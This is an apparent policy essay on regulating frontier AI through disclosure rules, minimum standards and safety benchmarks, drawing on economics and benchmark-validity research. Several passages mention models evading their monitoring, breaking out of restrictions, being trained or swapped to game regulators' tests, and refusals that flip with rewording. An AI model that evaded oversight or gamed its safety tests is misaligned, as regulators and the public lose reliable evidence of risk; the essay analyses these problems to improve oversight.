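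Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested in a laboratory whether people are as sceptical about silence as the theory requires. A sender had private information and could reveal or withhold it, and a receiver had to act on whatever the sender revealed. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended closely on how they expected receivers to react, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback.

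A little leniency from buyers is enough to stop the unravelling. If buyers pay 2.5 for a silent developer's model, the developers with scores of 1 and 2 can both stay silent indefinitely. The finding about feedback is especially worrying for catastrophic risk, because buyers may get no feedback until the catastrophe. But a laboratory game is very different from a bank choosing an AI supplier, and a large customer can pay someone to ask why a result is missing.

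Even perfectly sceptical buyers can't complete the unravelling if some sellers don't know their own quality. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) build their model in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* around this problem. Suppose that 50 of 100 developers have never tested their models and the other 50 have, with ten at each score from 1 to 5. Suppose also that the untested models average 3. If the tested developers with scores of 1 and 2 keep silent, the silent group has 70 members with an average score of about 2.6. A developer with a 3 will publish, but one with a 2 won't, because buyers can't tell it from a developer that never tested. The 20 lowest scores stay hidden even though buyers judge the silent group correctly.

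### Why a duty to disclose can reduce testing

If a rule only requires developers to publish the safety test results they have, they can avoid disclosure by not producing any results.

*Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) describes the paradox that a seller will decline to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. When disclosure is voluntary and testing is cheap, buyers assume that a silent seller has tested its product and disliked the result, so the seller may as well test and publish. Under a mandate, a law-abiding seller with a bad result would have published it, so buyers can believe that a silent seller doesn't know its product's quality rather than assume it is hiding a bad result.

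Suppose a developer is deciding whether to run an optional test that costs 2. A good result, which has a 70% chance, would gain it 5 in sales and reputation. A bad result would lose it 20 if disclosed. Assume for now that the developer loses nothing by staying silent.

| Rule | Value of testing | Value of not testing | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| It may hide a bad result | 3.5 - 2 = 1.5 | 0 | Tests, and publishes only good news |
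| It must disclose any result | 3.5 - 6 - 2 = -4.5 | 0 | Doesn't test |
| It must disclose any result, and having none costs 6 | -4.5 | -6 | Tests and publishes |
| It must test and disclose | -4.5 | Not allowed | Tests and publishes |

The second row is the worst for safety because nobody learns the bad news. Under the first rule, the public never hears it either, but the developer does and might fix the model. The size of the problem depends on how much the developer loses from a bad result. If it could repair the model and keep its total loss below 5, testing would be worthwhile even under mandatory disclosure.

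Polinsky and Shavell reach a less pessimistic result than this example. In their model, a mandate reduces testing but doesn't necessarily end it, because a company that knows its product's risk can still set a better price. They also find that either voluntary or mandatory disclosure can be better for society. Voluntary disclosure leads to more testing and therefore more published good news, while mandatory disclosure reveals the bad news that companies already have. The case for a mandate is stronger for catastrophic risk than for most products, since the public gains much more from learning that an AI model could help make a weapon than from seeing another reassuring score. In their basic model, though, a company can't use what it learns to make the product safer, which is a major reason to want AI developers to test.

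Tougher enforcement doesn't necessarily solve this. Suppose a developer that hides a bad result and gets caught loses the usual 20 plus a fine of 10. With a 10% chance of getting caught, testing is still worth 0.6, so the developer tests and hides any bad result. At 20% the value falls to -0.3 and the developer stops testing. The regulator would see concealment disappear and might think the policy had worked. Dahm, González and Porteiro (2018), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, find more generally that stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting but also discourages companies from looking for information.

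Damages paid to buyers can also reduce disclosure. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) models a seller who owes the buyer damages for withholding what it knows. In this model, raising the damages or the chance of detection makes the seller disclose less often, probably because buyers who can claim compensation later have less need to lower their offer when the seller discloses nothing. A fine paid to the state, as under California's law, shouldn't have that effect.

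Penalising the absence of a result, whatever the reason for it, does help, and so does requiring the test itself. Polinsky and Shavell observe that if a government could perfectly control how much companies investigate, it should make them disclose what they find. In practice, regulators know too little to exercise that control well. American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one, and require mattress makers to test for fire resistance but not for toxic smoke. A rule that only required "a biology test" of an AI model would leave even larger gaps, because the developer could choose easy questions or put little effort into eliciting the model's capabilities.

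The market may not produce informative tests either. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) studies sellers who choose both the test and what to reveal, and concludes that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate. A system card that reports only that a model stayed below the company's own threshold would fit this pattern.

For some tests, the disincentive to frontier developers is probably small. Developers want to know how well their models write code or reason about biology because customers pay for those abilities, and the results also help measure danger. The disincentive should be stronger for tests with little commercial use, such as an expensive trial of whether novices can do laboratory work with the model's help, or a determined attempt to make a model evade its monitoring. A law that makes companies follow their own frameworks gives some protection,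 but a company that expects a bad result can leave that test out of its framework.

### Who has to respond

In their 2007 book *Full Disclosure*, the policy scholars Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil describe the steps that must happen before disclosure reduces a risk. People must notice and understand the information, and it must change what they do. Their choices must matter to the company, which must then recognise why people are acting differently and respond by reducing the risk rather than by making the numbers look better. If each of these five steps happened four times out of five, independently of the others, all five would happen only about a third of the time.

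Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* rates the law fairly well on the volume of information disclosed but finds no check on whether readers understand it. It also criticises the law for requiring companies to disclose only their intentions. That is a little harsh, since large developers must also summarise the results of their risk assessments.

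A more basic problem is that catastrophic risk gives customers little reason to avoid a product. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a customer buys a product if its value to them is at least the price plus the harm they expect to suffer from it (*v ≥ p + h*). That makes sense for a drug with side effects, but if an AI model helps a stranger attack a power grid, nearly all the harm falls on people who never bought the model, so the customer's *h* is close to zero.

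A software company might pay $100,000 a year for a coding model worth $150,000 to it. Suppose the system card reports a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model will contribute to a $5 billion disaster, an expected loss of $5 million. The company's own share of that loss may be a few dollars, and the risk will hardly change if one customer leaves. Conscience or fear of bad publicity might lead the company to cancel, but it has a financial interest in keeping the model. A high score on a hacking test could even attract customers, because security firms want models that are good at finding flaws in software.

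Disclosure therefore has to work mainly through other readers. A regulator is the closest to Milgrom's sceptical decision-maker, since it can compare filings from several companies and learn what a complete one looks like. But it also needs the power to act on an alarming result, which the European Commission has. Under a pure transparency mandate, a regulator can only hope that the result persuades legislators.

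Courts can use disclosures as evidence of what a developer knew before a disaster, which makes it harder for the developer to plead ignorance. How much this matters depends on the liability rule. Polinsky and Shavell find that voluntary and mandatory disclosure lead to the same outcome under strict liability, where a company pays for harm however careful it was. Customers know they will be compensated, so they don't need the information, and the company already bears the cost of the harm. Under a negligence rule, where only careless companies pay, disclosure and testing are again in conflict. This makes strict liability look attractive for AI, because it gives the developer a financial reason to learn about the risk. But the result assumes full compensation. A developer with $50 billion in assets can't pay for a $500 billion disaster, so it would still have reason to take too much risk.

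Insurers could raise a company's premium after a bad test result, before anyone gets hurt, which is one of the most direct responses a disclosure could produce. But they would have to estimate the probability of an event with almost no history of claims, and they may prefer to exclude it from the policy.

Only employees can compare the system card with what they saw during testing. They can object, resign or go to the authorities, and a published promise gives them a specific commitment to cite. Outside researchers are probably best placed to notice that a test was too easy, if they get enough detail about how the developer ran it. They can't make the company do anything, so their findings matter only if a journalist, regulator or large customer acts on them.

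### The case for disclosure in AI

The experts Governor Newsom consulted after vetoing SB 1047 argue for disclosure mainly as a way to inform policy. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) note that developers know the most about their models' capabilities and risks, but the industry has not settled on what to publish. They expect mandatory disclosure to help consumers and the public make better decisions and to give policymakers evidence for later rules. They did not endorse any particular bill.

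Much of the argument rests on the example of tobacco. By the 1950s there was strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, and the companies' own research confirmed the harm. Yet in 1954 the manufacturers paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. The companies lobbied against strong warnings, and the first regulation, in 1966, required only a single line on the packet saying that smoking might be hazardous. Lawsuits eventually exposed the internal evidence, and a 1998 settlement committed the companies to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years.

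Unravelling failed in the tobacco industry. Buyers didn't assume the worst, partly because the companies were misleading them, so even the condition that companies don't lie didn't hold. But smokers were the main victims and could at least decide to quit, which makes tobacco a poor model for harm to bystanders. The energy industry, another of the report's cases, is closer to catastrophic AI risk. Energy companies' internal simulations predicted several harms from climate change, and the report argues that independent assessment could have helped policymakers act on that information. These cases come from industries where secrecy turned out badly, so they show how concealment can delay regulation but don't show how often a disclosure law would have prevented it. Bommasani and colleagues note that AI companies need not have the same motives. They also conclude from tobacco that transparency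 alone is not enough, and recommend outside verification, protection for whistleblowers and legal protection for independent testers.

AI companies have also proposed transparency rules. Like SB 53, Anthropic's 2025 *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and release a system card with each new model. Developers would also have to name an executive responsible for compliance and certify publicly that they had followed the framework. The proposal would ban intentionally false or materially misleading statements about compliance and let the attorney general seek civil penalties if a company didn't correct a violation within 30 days.

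The proposal addresses several of the conditions for unravelling. It makes silence illegal, and its ban on false statements makes disclosures more believable. It also requires developers to describe how they will assess catastrophic risks, including through capability evaluations, so a company couldn't plead ignorance. But the company still chooses the tests, and could choose weak ones. The definition of catastrophic risk is also narrow. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and harmful autonomous behaviour, but doesn't separately list cyberattacks by a person using a model.

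Readers could fairly question Anthropic's motives, since a company that already publishes this material loses little when the law makes its rivals do the same. The five-developer example would also predict that a company that thought it had a 4 or a 5 would publish. That doesn't make the proposal bad, and Anthropic's more recent draft bill goes well beyond disclosure.

### Overload and dangerous details

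The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider make the best-known case against mandated disclosure in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014). They argue that people mostly don't read disclosures, often can't understand the ones they read, and have too many other decisions to make. Shorter forms don't help much, because the choice itself is still complicated. Each new mandate looks cheap and reasonable on its own, so lawmakers keep adding them, and when one fails they tend to ask for more or better disclosure. A mandate can also give them an excuse not to pass a rule that would work.

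This critique is hard to dispute as a prediction about ordinary users, since very few people will read a system card before using a chatbot. It applies less to regulators and researchers, because Ben-Shahar and Schneider are mainly concerned with disclosures meant to help ordinary people make unfamiliar choices, such as taking out a mortgage or agreeing to surgery. Specialists who read system cards as part of their job can compare them and get better at interpreting them.

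Their political point, that a weak disclosure rule can take the place of a stronger one, is harder to answer, and the one-line cigarette warning is a good example. In California, however, the stronger rule had already failed when the legislature turned to disclosure, so SB 53 probably didn't displace anything. Illinois has since added an outside audit to the same basic design, which suggests that a disclosure law can also be a first step toward a stronger one.

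The other main objection is that safety disclosures can help attackers. Suppose a developer reports that its filters stopped 98% of dangerous biology requests, and that most failures occurred when users split a request into small laboratory questions. A researcher needs that explanation to judge whether the filters are any good, but an attacker could use it as instructions. The same goes for a detailed description of how testers drew out a model's hacking ability. An explosives manual carries a similar risk, but a system card also describes a product that the attacker can use immediately.

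Most of this danger comes from disclosing the attack method rather than the test result. A developer can publish the 98% figure, how many attempts the testers made and what it decided to do, while keeping the successful attack private. It can also delay publishing the details until it has fixed the weakness, as software companies commonly do with security flaws, although that works less well if older copies of the model are still in circulation. Anthropic's framework allows companies to redact information that would materially compromise public safety or the model's security, if they briefly identify and justify each omission.

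Redaction brings back the problem of the 100 developers, where the worst could hide among those with an innocent reason for silence. A reader can't tell whether a blacked-out paragraph contained dangerous information or an embarrassing score, and assuming the worst would be unfair to a company that was protecting the public. The company's justification for a redaction helps only if someone can check it against the original text. A regulator who receives the full text can do this, and so can an auditor with the right security clearance. If a rule only requires the company to keep a copy, as California's does, the justification goes unchecked until someone has a reason to ask for that copy.

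## Theory: when a required pass mark makes products safer

Disclosure reduces a risk only if someone who learns of it can put pressure on the developer. A required pass mark works without that pressure, because the developer can't sell a model that fails the test, even to customers who don't mind the risk. A common test also makes results comparable and gives the regulator a clear rule to enforce. If the limit is 50%, a score of 58% is a violation, whereas California's attorney general has to show that a company broke a framework it wrote itself.

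ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* describes the weaknesses of a pure disclosure law. Under SB 53, a large company can drop a promise it regrets, or state, in effect, that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it thinks them unimportant. The second example is a bit extreme, since a company that published such a statement would be inviting stricter legislation. A more serious gap is that SB 53 doesn't itself require a developer to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it finds in a model already on sale, unless the developer's own framework promised to. ARI wants agencies to set and enforce minimum standards, but it doesn't ask for a fixed score on a fixed test, so its argument supports a required level of safety more directly than a required benchmark.

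### Minimum standards

Hayne Leland made the classic economic argument for minimum standards in *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979). He considers a market where sellers know their own quality but can't credibly show it, so the chain of disclosures that would reveal everyone's quality never starts. Buyers pay for average quality. The best sellers have higher costs, so they leave, which lowers the average and drives out the next best.

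The five developers with safety scores from 1 to 5 can illustrate this. Let each score also be the model's value to buyers, and let supplying the model cost 85% of that value. Buyers first offer the average, which is 3. The developers with a 4 and a 5 have costs of 3.4 and 4.25, so they leave. The average drops to 2 and the developer with a 3 leaves, then the one with a 2. Only the worst developer is left. A minimum standard changes who stays:

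| Lowest score allowed | Who stays in the market | Value to buyers minus costs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 3 and 4 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 4 and 5 | 1.35 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.75 |

The best standard here is 4. A standard of 5 is still better than none, but it removes a product that was worth more than it cost.

Leland finds that standards are most likely to help where buyers care a lot about quality, quality is cheap to provide, and demand doesn't fall much when prices rise. He also finds that an industry that sets its own standard will probably set it too high, since keeping rivals out raises prices. Large AI developers might prefer a test that is easy for them and expensive for a newcomer, which could be too lenient on them and too strict on newcomers.

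Other economists are more doubtful. In a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Metzger confirms that the market failure is general but shows that whether a minimum standard helps depends partly on suppliers' costs. Jonathan Berk of Stanford's business school and a co-author go further. In research described by Stanford GSB (2018), they argue that prices already fall to reflect the presence of charlatans, so forcing them out mainly reduces competition and raises prices for everyone. They find that even informing buyers about quality can leave them worse off. According to the blog Healthcare Economist, Leland himself thought certification would probably be better than a ban, presumably because buyers who don't mind lower quality could still choose it.

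These objections are strong if buyers bear the consequences of a bad product, but much weaker for catastrophic AI risk. The price of a model won't fall to reflect the danger to people who never bought it, and a certificate won't protect them from a customer who ignores it. The harm to competition still matters, because there are so few frontier developers that removing even one could noticeably raise prices.

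### How often the wrong models pass

Chen and Serfes (2011) point out in *Minimum quality standard regulation under imperfect quality observability* that most theory on minimum standards assumes companies comply. But even when everyone is honest, a test that uses a sample of questions will wrongly pass some models and wrongly fail others.

China's refusal test, for example, has a pass mark of 95%, or 285 refusals out of 300. A model that would refuse 93% of all such questions will refuse 279 on average, with a standard deviation of √(300 × 0.93 × 0.07), or about 4.4, so it will sometimes pass by luck.

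| True refusal rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 92% | 4% |
| 93% | 11% |
| 94% | 27% |
| 95% | 55% |
| 96% | 85% |
| 97% | 99% |

(These figures use the normal approximation. The exact ones differ by up to about two percentage points.)

The test is good at telling a 92% model from a 97% one but poor at telling 94% from 96%. Retakes make the test less reliable. With fresh questions each time, the 93% model has a 29% chance of passing at least once in three attempts and a 68% chance in ten. A pass mark therefore doesn't mean much unless the rule limits retakes or counts every attempt.

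A regulator that wanted 95% confidence that a model's true rate was at least 95% would have to require 292 refusals out of 300. A model with a true rate of 97% would then fail more than half the time. Only asking more questions reduces both kinds of error at once. China's main requirement, 90% acceptable answers in a sample of 1,000, therefore separates models above and below the pass mark more reliably. A model with a true rate of 88% would pass about 3% of the time, and one at 92% about 99%. These figures hold only if the questions are a random sample of the ones that matter. If the provider fills the bank with mild questions, a bigger sample only gives a more precise estimate of how the model answers mild questions.

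Rare failures are much harder to test for. If a model fails each trial independently with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after *n* clean trials, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*:

- 30 clean trials rule out a failure rate above about 10%.
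- 300 clean trials rule out a rate above about 1%.
- 3 million clean trials rule out a rate above about one in a million.

If users made 10 million requests of the tested kind, a 1% failure rate would mean 100,000 failures, so 300 clean trials offer little reassurance. A single failure would raise the number of trials needed for the one-in-a-million claim to about 4.7 million. The trials also have to be independent, and 300 rewordings of one request are not. Attackers raise the failure rate because they look for requests that work instead of picking them at random.

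These numbers make it very hard to test for rare misbehavior, such as an agent breaking out of its restrictions in one task in a million. They matter less for testing what a model can do. If a model can guide novices through a laboratory procedure, it can probably do so fairly often, so a few dozen trials should show it. But if none of 30 novices succeeds in an uplift trial, the true success rate could still be 1 in 11, and a determined group could recruit more than 11 people.

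### Higher scores without more safety

If a model must reach a set score before it can be sold, developers will work to raise that score. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, study an employee who divides effort among several tasks, some easier to measure than others. Stronger rewards for the easily measured tasks draw effort away from the rest. A teacher paid by exam results, for example, may stop teaching anything the exam leaves out. In some cases a fixed salary with no reward for measured results works best, because it gives the employee no reason to neglect the other work.

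Suppose a developer has ten safety researchers and two jobs for them. One is making the model refuse ordinary dangerous questions, which the official test measures. The other is making it resist unusual attacks, which the test doesn't measure. On either job, the first five researchers prevent 30 accidents and the next five prevent only 10 more. An even split therefore prevents 60 accidents. If the pass mark leads the developer to put all ten on refusals, its score rises but it prevents only 40 accidents.

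The example assumes that the two jobs compete for the same people. Some safety work helps with both, though, and a company worried about failing might hire more researchers. A pass mark does the most harm when the developer was already doing good safety work that the test didn't measure, and the least when it was doing no safety work.

Goodhart's law is the better-known version of the problem. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that statistical relationships tend to break down once governments use them for control. A biology score might track danger quite well as long as nobody trains against the test. But a developer that needs a low score could train its model to fail the test's questions while leaving related knowledge intact, and the score would no longer be a good measure of the danger.

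The Chinese standard comes close to encouraging this. One training measure it suggests, in CSET's translation, is to use a bank of questions that provoke risky answers "to optimize the model" and then to test again. Fixing the faults a test finds is a purpose of testing, but if the second test reuses the same questions, nobody can tell whether the model has become safer in general or has memorised how to answer those questions.

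### Publishing the test or keeping it secret

Keeping the questions secret doesn't always make products safer. Suppose a regulator can test for only two of ten dangers. Fixing a danger costs the developer 3, and failing the test for a danger costs it 10. If the regulator announces which two it will test, the developer fixes those two. If the regulator picks two at random and keeps the choice secret, each unfixed danger has a 20% chance of costing the developer 10, or 2 on average. That is less than the 3 it costs to fix the danger, so the developer fixes nothing.

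Now suppose a failure costs the developer 20. If the test is announced, the developer still fixes two dangers. If the test is secret, each unfixed danger costs the developer 4 on average, so it fixes all ten. Edward Lazear (2006) makes this argument about drivers and schoolchildren in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*. Losing the right to release a frontier model would be extremely expensive, which favours secret tests for AI, provided the regulator would actually withdraw that right.

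Secrecy has drawbacks that this example leaves out. Outside researchers can't check whether the questions are good, and a company that fails will reasonably want to see the evidence against it. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can usually record the questions, so each use makes the test less secret. A sensible compromise, similar to what exam boards do, is to publish the topics, the scoring and some sample questions, keep the live questions private, and publish them once they are no longer used.

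*Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) studies how a regulator should design a test when a company can secretly fake its inputs at a cost. An AI developer might submit a specially trained version of its model, much as Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to behave differently in emissions tests. The paper first finds that the regulator should set the pass mark above the standard it wants companies to meet. If the standard and the mark are both 80, a company with a true score of 75 needs to fake only five points. Raising the mark to 90 makes faking more expensive for that company, but a company with an 85, which could have passed honestly at 80, then has to inflate its score too.

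The second finding is that the best test gives companies below the true standard some chance of approval, because a company with a fair chance of passing honestly has less reason to cheat. That might be tolerable for a minor product, but a regulator could hardly announce that it will deliberately approve some models that might help cause a pandemic. For catastrophic risks, it makes more sense to spend money on making cheating harder, for instance by checking that the tested model is the one the company releases.

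### Pass marks compared with other rules

*Management-Based Regulation* (Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of a company's work they govern, which can be how it plans, what it does, or what results it gets.

| Kind of rule | What the law fixes | Example for AI | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management-based | How the company plans | Write a safety framework and follow it | Companies differ and results are hard to measure |
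| Technology-based | A particular measure | Store model weights on encrypted servers | One measure works for nearly everyone |
| Performance-based | A result | Score no more than 50% on a biology test | The regulator can measure the result it cares about |

The American state laws are mostly management-based, with disclosure added. A benchmark with a pass mark resembles a performance-based rule because it leaves the developer free to choose how to meet the limit, but a test score is only a proxy for the chance of a catastrophe, which is what the public cares about. On Coglianese and Lazer's reasoning, this favours management-based rules for now. Coglianese also warns, in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2017), that the case for performance-based rules rests largely on theory, despite their popularity.

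A related debate concerns how specific regulation should be. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares principles, such as a duty to make frontier systems safe and secure, with detailed rules, such as a duty to follow a set evaluation protocol. Rules are easier to enforce and make it clearer to companies what they must do, but they go out of date and encourage companies to comply superficially or look for loopholes. Principles last longer and leave room for better safety methods, but they cost more to enforce and officials may apply them unevenly.

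Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles under close supervision, quickly building the regulator's expertise, and adding more rules as knowledge improves. Their advice assumes, among other things, that the risks are poorly understood, that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed requirements. They accept that relying more on rules might be better if those assumptions are wrong.

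Some of their own criteria weigh against waiting. They say that specific rules, or at least close oversight, make more sense when a company's interests diverge from the public's, which is the central problem with catastrophic risk. They also accept that some requirements could already be rules, such as a duty to evaluate a model for dangerous capabilities before release. That duty has no pass mark, so a government could make testing compulsory now and set the required score later, much as the Senate bill for testing at the Energy Department would do.

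Schuett and colleagues also ask who should fill in the details. Legislatures are usually the slowest to update rules. Standards bodies can also be slow if many members have to agree, and companies may dominate them. A regulator with its own experts seems best placed to set a pass mark, but it has to hire them first.

### Objections to benchmarks and the replies

A more radical objection is that no benchmark can yet support a pass mark. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) contrasts AI tests with crash tests. Engineers understand the physics of a collision, so they can expect a car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h to withstand a slower one too. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI models, so good behaviour on the tested questions doesn't guarantee good behaviour on others, even very similar ones.

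To show this, they took 160 dangerous requests from an existing safety benchmark and wrote each in 20 ways, changing only details such as capital letters, punctuation and the introductory sentence. They gave every version to 11 models, and another AI model judged whether each of the 35,200 answers was a proper refusal. For most models, the safety score varied by at least 5 percentage points across the versions, and for one, Mixtral 8x7B, it varied by as much as 20. Some models refused a request in one format and answered it in another.

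A 5-point difference is only about eight requests out of 160, so the smaller swings are less dramatic than they sound. The models were also fairly small, with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, and none was at the frontier. The experiment still shows that a developer could gain several points by choosing a convenient format. A regulator could make the test harder to game by testing many formats and counting the worst result. The test would still cover only the formats someone had thought of.

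The deeper argument, that a pass guarantees nothing, seems right, but a test can still be worth requiring because a failure is often much stronger evidence than a pass. If a model gives working instructions for a weapon in response to one of 20 wordings of a request, the regulator knows the model can do so and can stop the release without a theory of neural networks. The argument is therefore a good reason not to treat a pass as proof of safety, but a weaker reason not to have a test. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of the problems with AI tests, similarly concludes that benchmarks need as much scrutiny as the models.

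Stanovsky and colleagues would regulate uses instead. High-risk uses, such as medical diagnosis, would need human oversight and audits of what the system does, while lower-risk ones would carry warnings. This plan is reasonable for a hospital, but it does little when someone asks a general chatbot for help with a pathogen. That person won't arrange for human oversight, and an audit of real-world results might come after the disaster.

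Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, has a narrower objection, to fixing today's technical standards in statute, and he praises the FRONTIER Act for not doing so. He expects any such criteria to have the wrong numbers at best and to be irrelevant at worst. He thinks even the model might in time be the wrong thing to regulate, because much of the risk could depend on how other companies customise and deploy it. He prefers to let licensed outside experts make the technical decisions.

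This is a strong argument against writing "50% on this biology test" into an act of Congress, but a much weaker one against letting an agency choose the test and replace it every year. However, developers need enough notice to plan, and an agency that can change the mark quickly can also change it to suit a favoured company. Requiring public reasons and a minimum notice period would limit these problems but make updates somewhat slower.

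ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes that a federal regulator set minimum standards for every covered developer's framework and revise them on a fixed cycle, using companies' published practices, government analysis and independent research. Developers would have to state the thresholds in their frameworks in terms of model behaviour or evaluation results. Technical requirements could loosen as safety science improved, but the margin of safety could never drop below the previous cycle's level. If one developer showed that a stronger measure was feasible, the regulator might require it of every covered developer in the next cycle.

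The floor would stop companies from quietly weakening their promises while leaving them free to exceed the minimum. But it might also make developers reluctant to reveal how much safety they can afford. It also assumes that regulators can compare margins of safety across different tests. If a new biology test replaces an old one, someone has to decide whether 40% on the new test is stricter than 50% on the old, and a rule against lowering standards gives companies a strong reason to dispute the answer. The floor could also lock in a first standard that turned out to be needlessly strict.

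King himself would use benchmarks less ambitiously, to decide which models the law covers. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it. If developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing, the law won't cover them. King would let officials move the threshold in either direction, and would also cover any model that scored high enough on any one of several benchmarks chosen and updated by the Commerce Department. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would then be covered if it did very well on, say, a demanding test of hacking ability. ARI also wants the regulator to eventually adopt a definition based on capabilities.

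Benchmarks seem better suited to deciding which models need extra scrutiny than to deciding which may go on sale. A model flagged by mistake faces extra paperwork and scrutiny, not a ban, so an imprecise test does less damage. Mistakes would still add up across tests. If each of five tests had an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless model, about 23% of harmless models would be flagged at least once.

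A developer could also hold down its score to stay outside the law, but only by giving up or hiding results that help sell the model. The practical difficulty is that a developer can't use a benchmark to learn in advance that it will need to secure its weights. A company can estimate its computing use before training starts, but Schuett and colleagues note that capabilities can appear unpredictably during training. A law would therefore probably need the computing threshold as well.

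## Measurement studies: how far AI safety tests can be trusted

Most careful studies of AI tests examine coding, mathematics and puzzle benchmarks, which measure a model's abilities rather than its safety. Their findings apply to safety tests only by analogy, but the analogy is fairly close, because a safety test on biology also uses questions, an answer key and software that runs the model. Developers and governments often keep dangerous questions private, which makes it harder for outsiders to find faults in them.

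A developer has good reason to complain about a fault that lowers its model's score on a coding test, but a reason to keep quiet about the same fault in a dangerous-capability test, where a lower score makes the model look safer.

### What a score measures

A test is valid if its score supports the claim that people draw from it. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks for validity. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, filtered them by keyword and with an AI model, and assigned the remaining papers to 29 experts.

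| What the benchmark's creators did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the test measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared the results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Estimated uncertainty or ran a statistical test | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions covered contested concepts, such as harmlessness. Researchers can tolerate that disagreement, but a company that failed a harmlessness test could dispute the word's meaning in court.

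The 16% figure is the most worrying for tests with a pass mark. A model can wrongly pass or fail because of which questions it happened to get, as in China's refusal test, and most benchmarks don't include an estimate of how large that effect is.

About one benchmark in eight took its questions only from data that were easy to get, which can limit what a high score shows. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. The examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a high score doesn't show that a model can handle larger numbers. A biology test built from university exams could have a similar gap, since those exams rarely include questions about why a cell culture died.

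These percentages are approximate. When two experts reviewed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, which probably include many of the safety tests in system cards.

An older worry is that safety tests actually measure general ability. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared safety benchmarks with measures of general capability across dozens of models. Many safety scores correlated strongly with general capability and with the amount of computing used in training. A developer could therefore train a bigger model and present its higher safety score as progress on safety.

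The same correlation would have a different effect in a dangerous-capability test. If a biology score mostly tracks general ability, capping that score at 50% also roughly caps how capable any model may be. Some people would welcome that, but legislators should know about this effect before they vote for such a cap.

Statistical methods can check for this. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) takes two criteria from psychology. Scores on tests of the same ability should correlate with each other, and they should correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities. The simplest model for this is *x = λf + e*, where *x* is the score, *f* is the underlying ability, *λ* is how strongly the score depends on that ability, and *e* is everything else, including luck and odd questions.

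If all quantities are standardized and the tests' errors are unrelated, two biology tests that each have a *λ* of 0.9 should correlate at 0.81. If they also correlate at 0.8 with a coding test, there is little evidence that they measure biology in particular. A regulator could run this check before adopting a test, but would need at least two tests for each danger and scores from many models.

### Broken questions

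In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark it had published 18 months earlier. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives growing contamination as the reason, meaning that the test's tasks or answers appear in models' training data. It recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but in July OpenAI audited that benchmark and withdrew the recommendation.

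In SWE-bench Pro, a model must add a feature to a real software project, and hidden tests check its code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents and a human researcher then judged 200 of the flagged tasks broken, or 27.4% of all public tasks. Five experienced software engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and this review found 249 broken, or 34.1%.

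Some hidden tests rejected correct code because they required details missing from the instructions, and others accepted incomplete code because they barely checked the new feature. The engineers found these overly lenient tests in 9.4% of the benchmark, more than twice as often as the agents did.

The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587. If 200 tasks were broken, only 531 were sound, so the top model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' count of broken tasks, it passed at least 105. Lax hidden tests probably explain some of those passes, and contamination may explain others. Part of the score therefore measured something other than the ability to write software.

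OpenAI was auditing a benchmark used to test its own models, but the findings embarrassed the company, which had publicly recommended the benchmark five months earlier. OpenAI closely reviewed only the flagged tasks, so the true number of faults could be higher.

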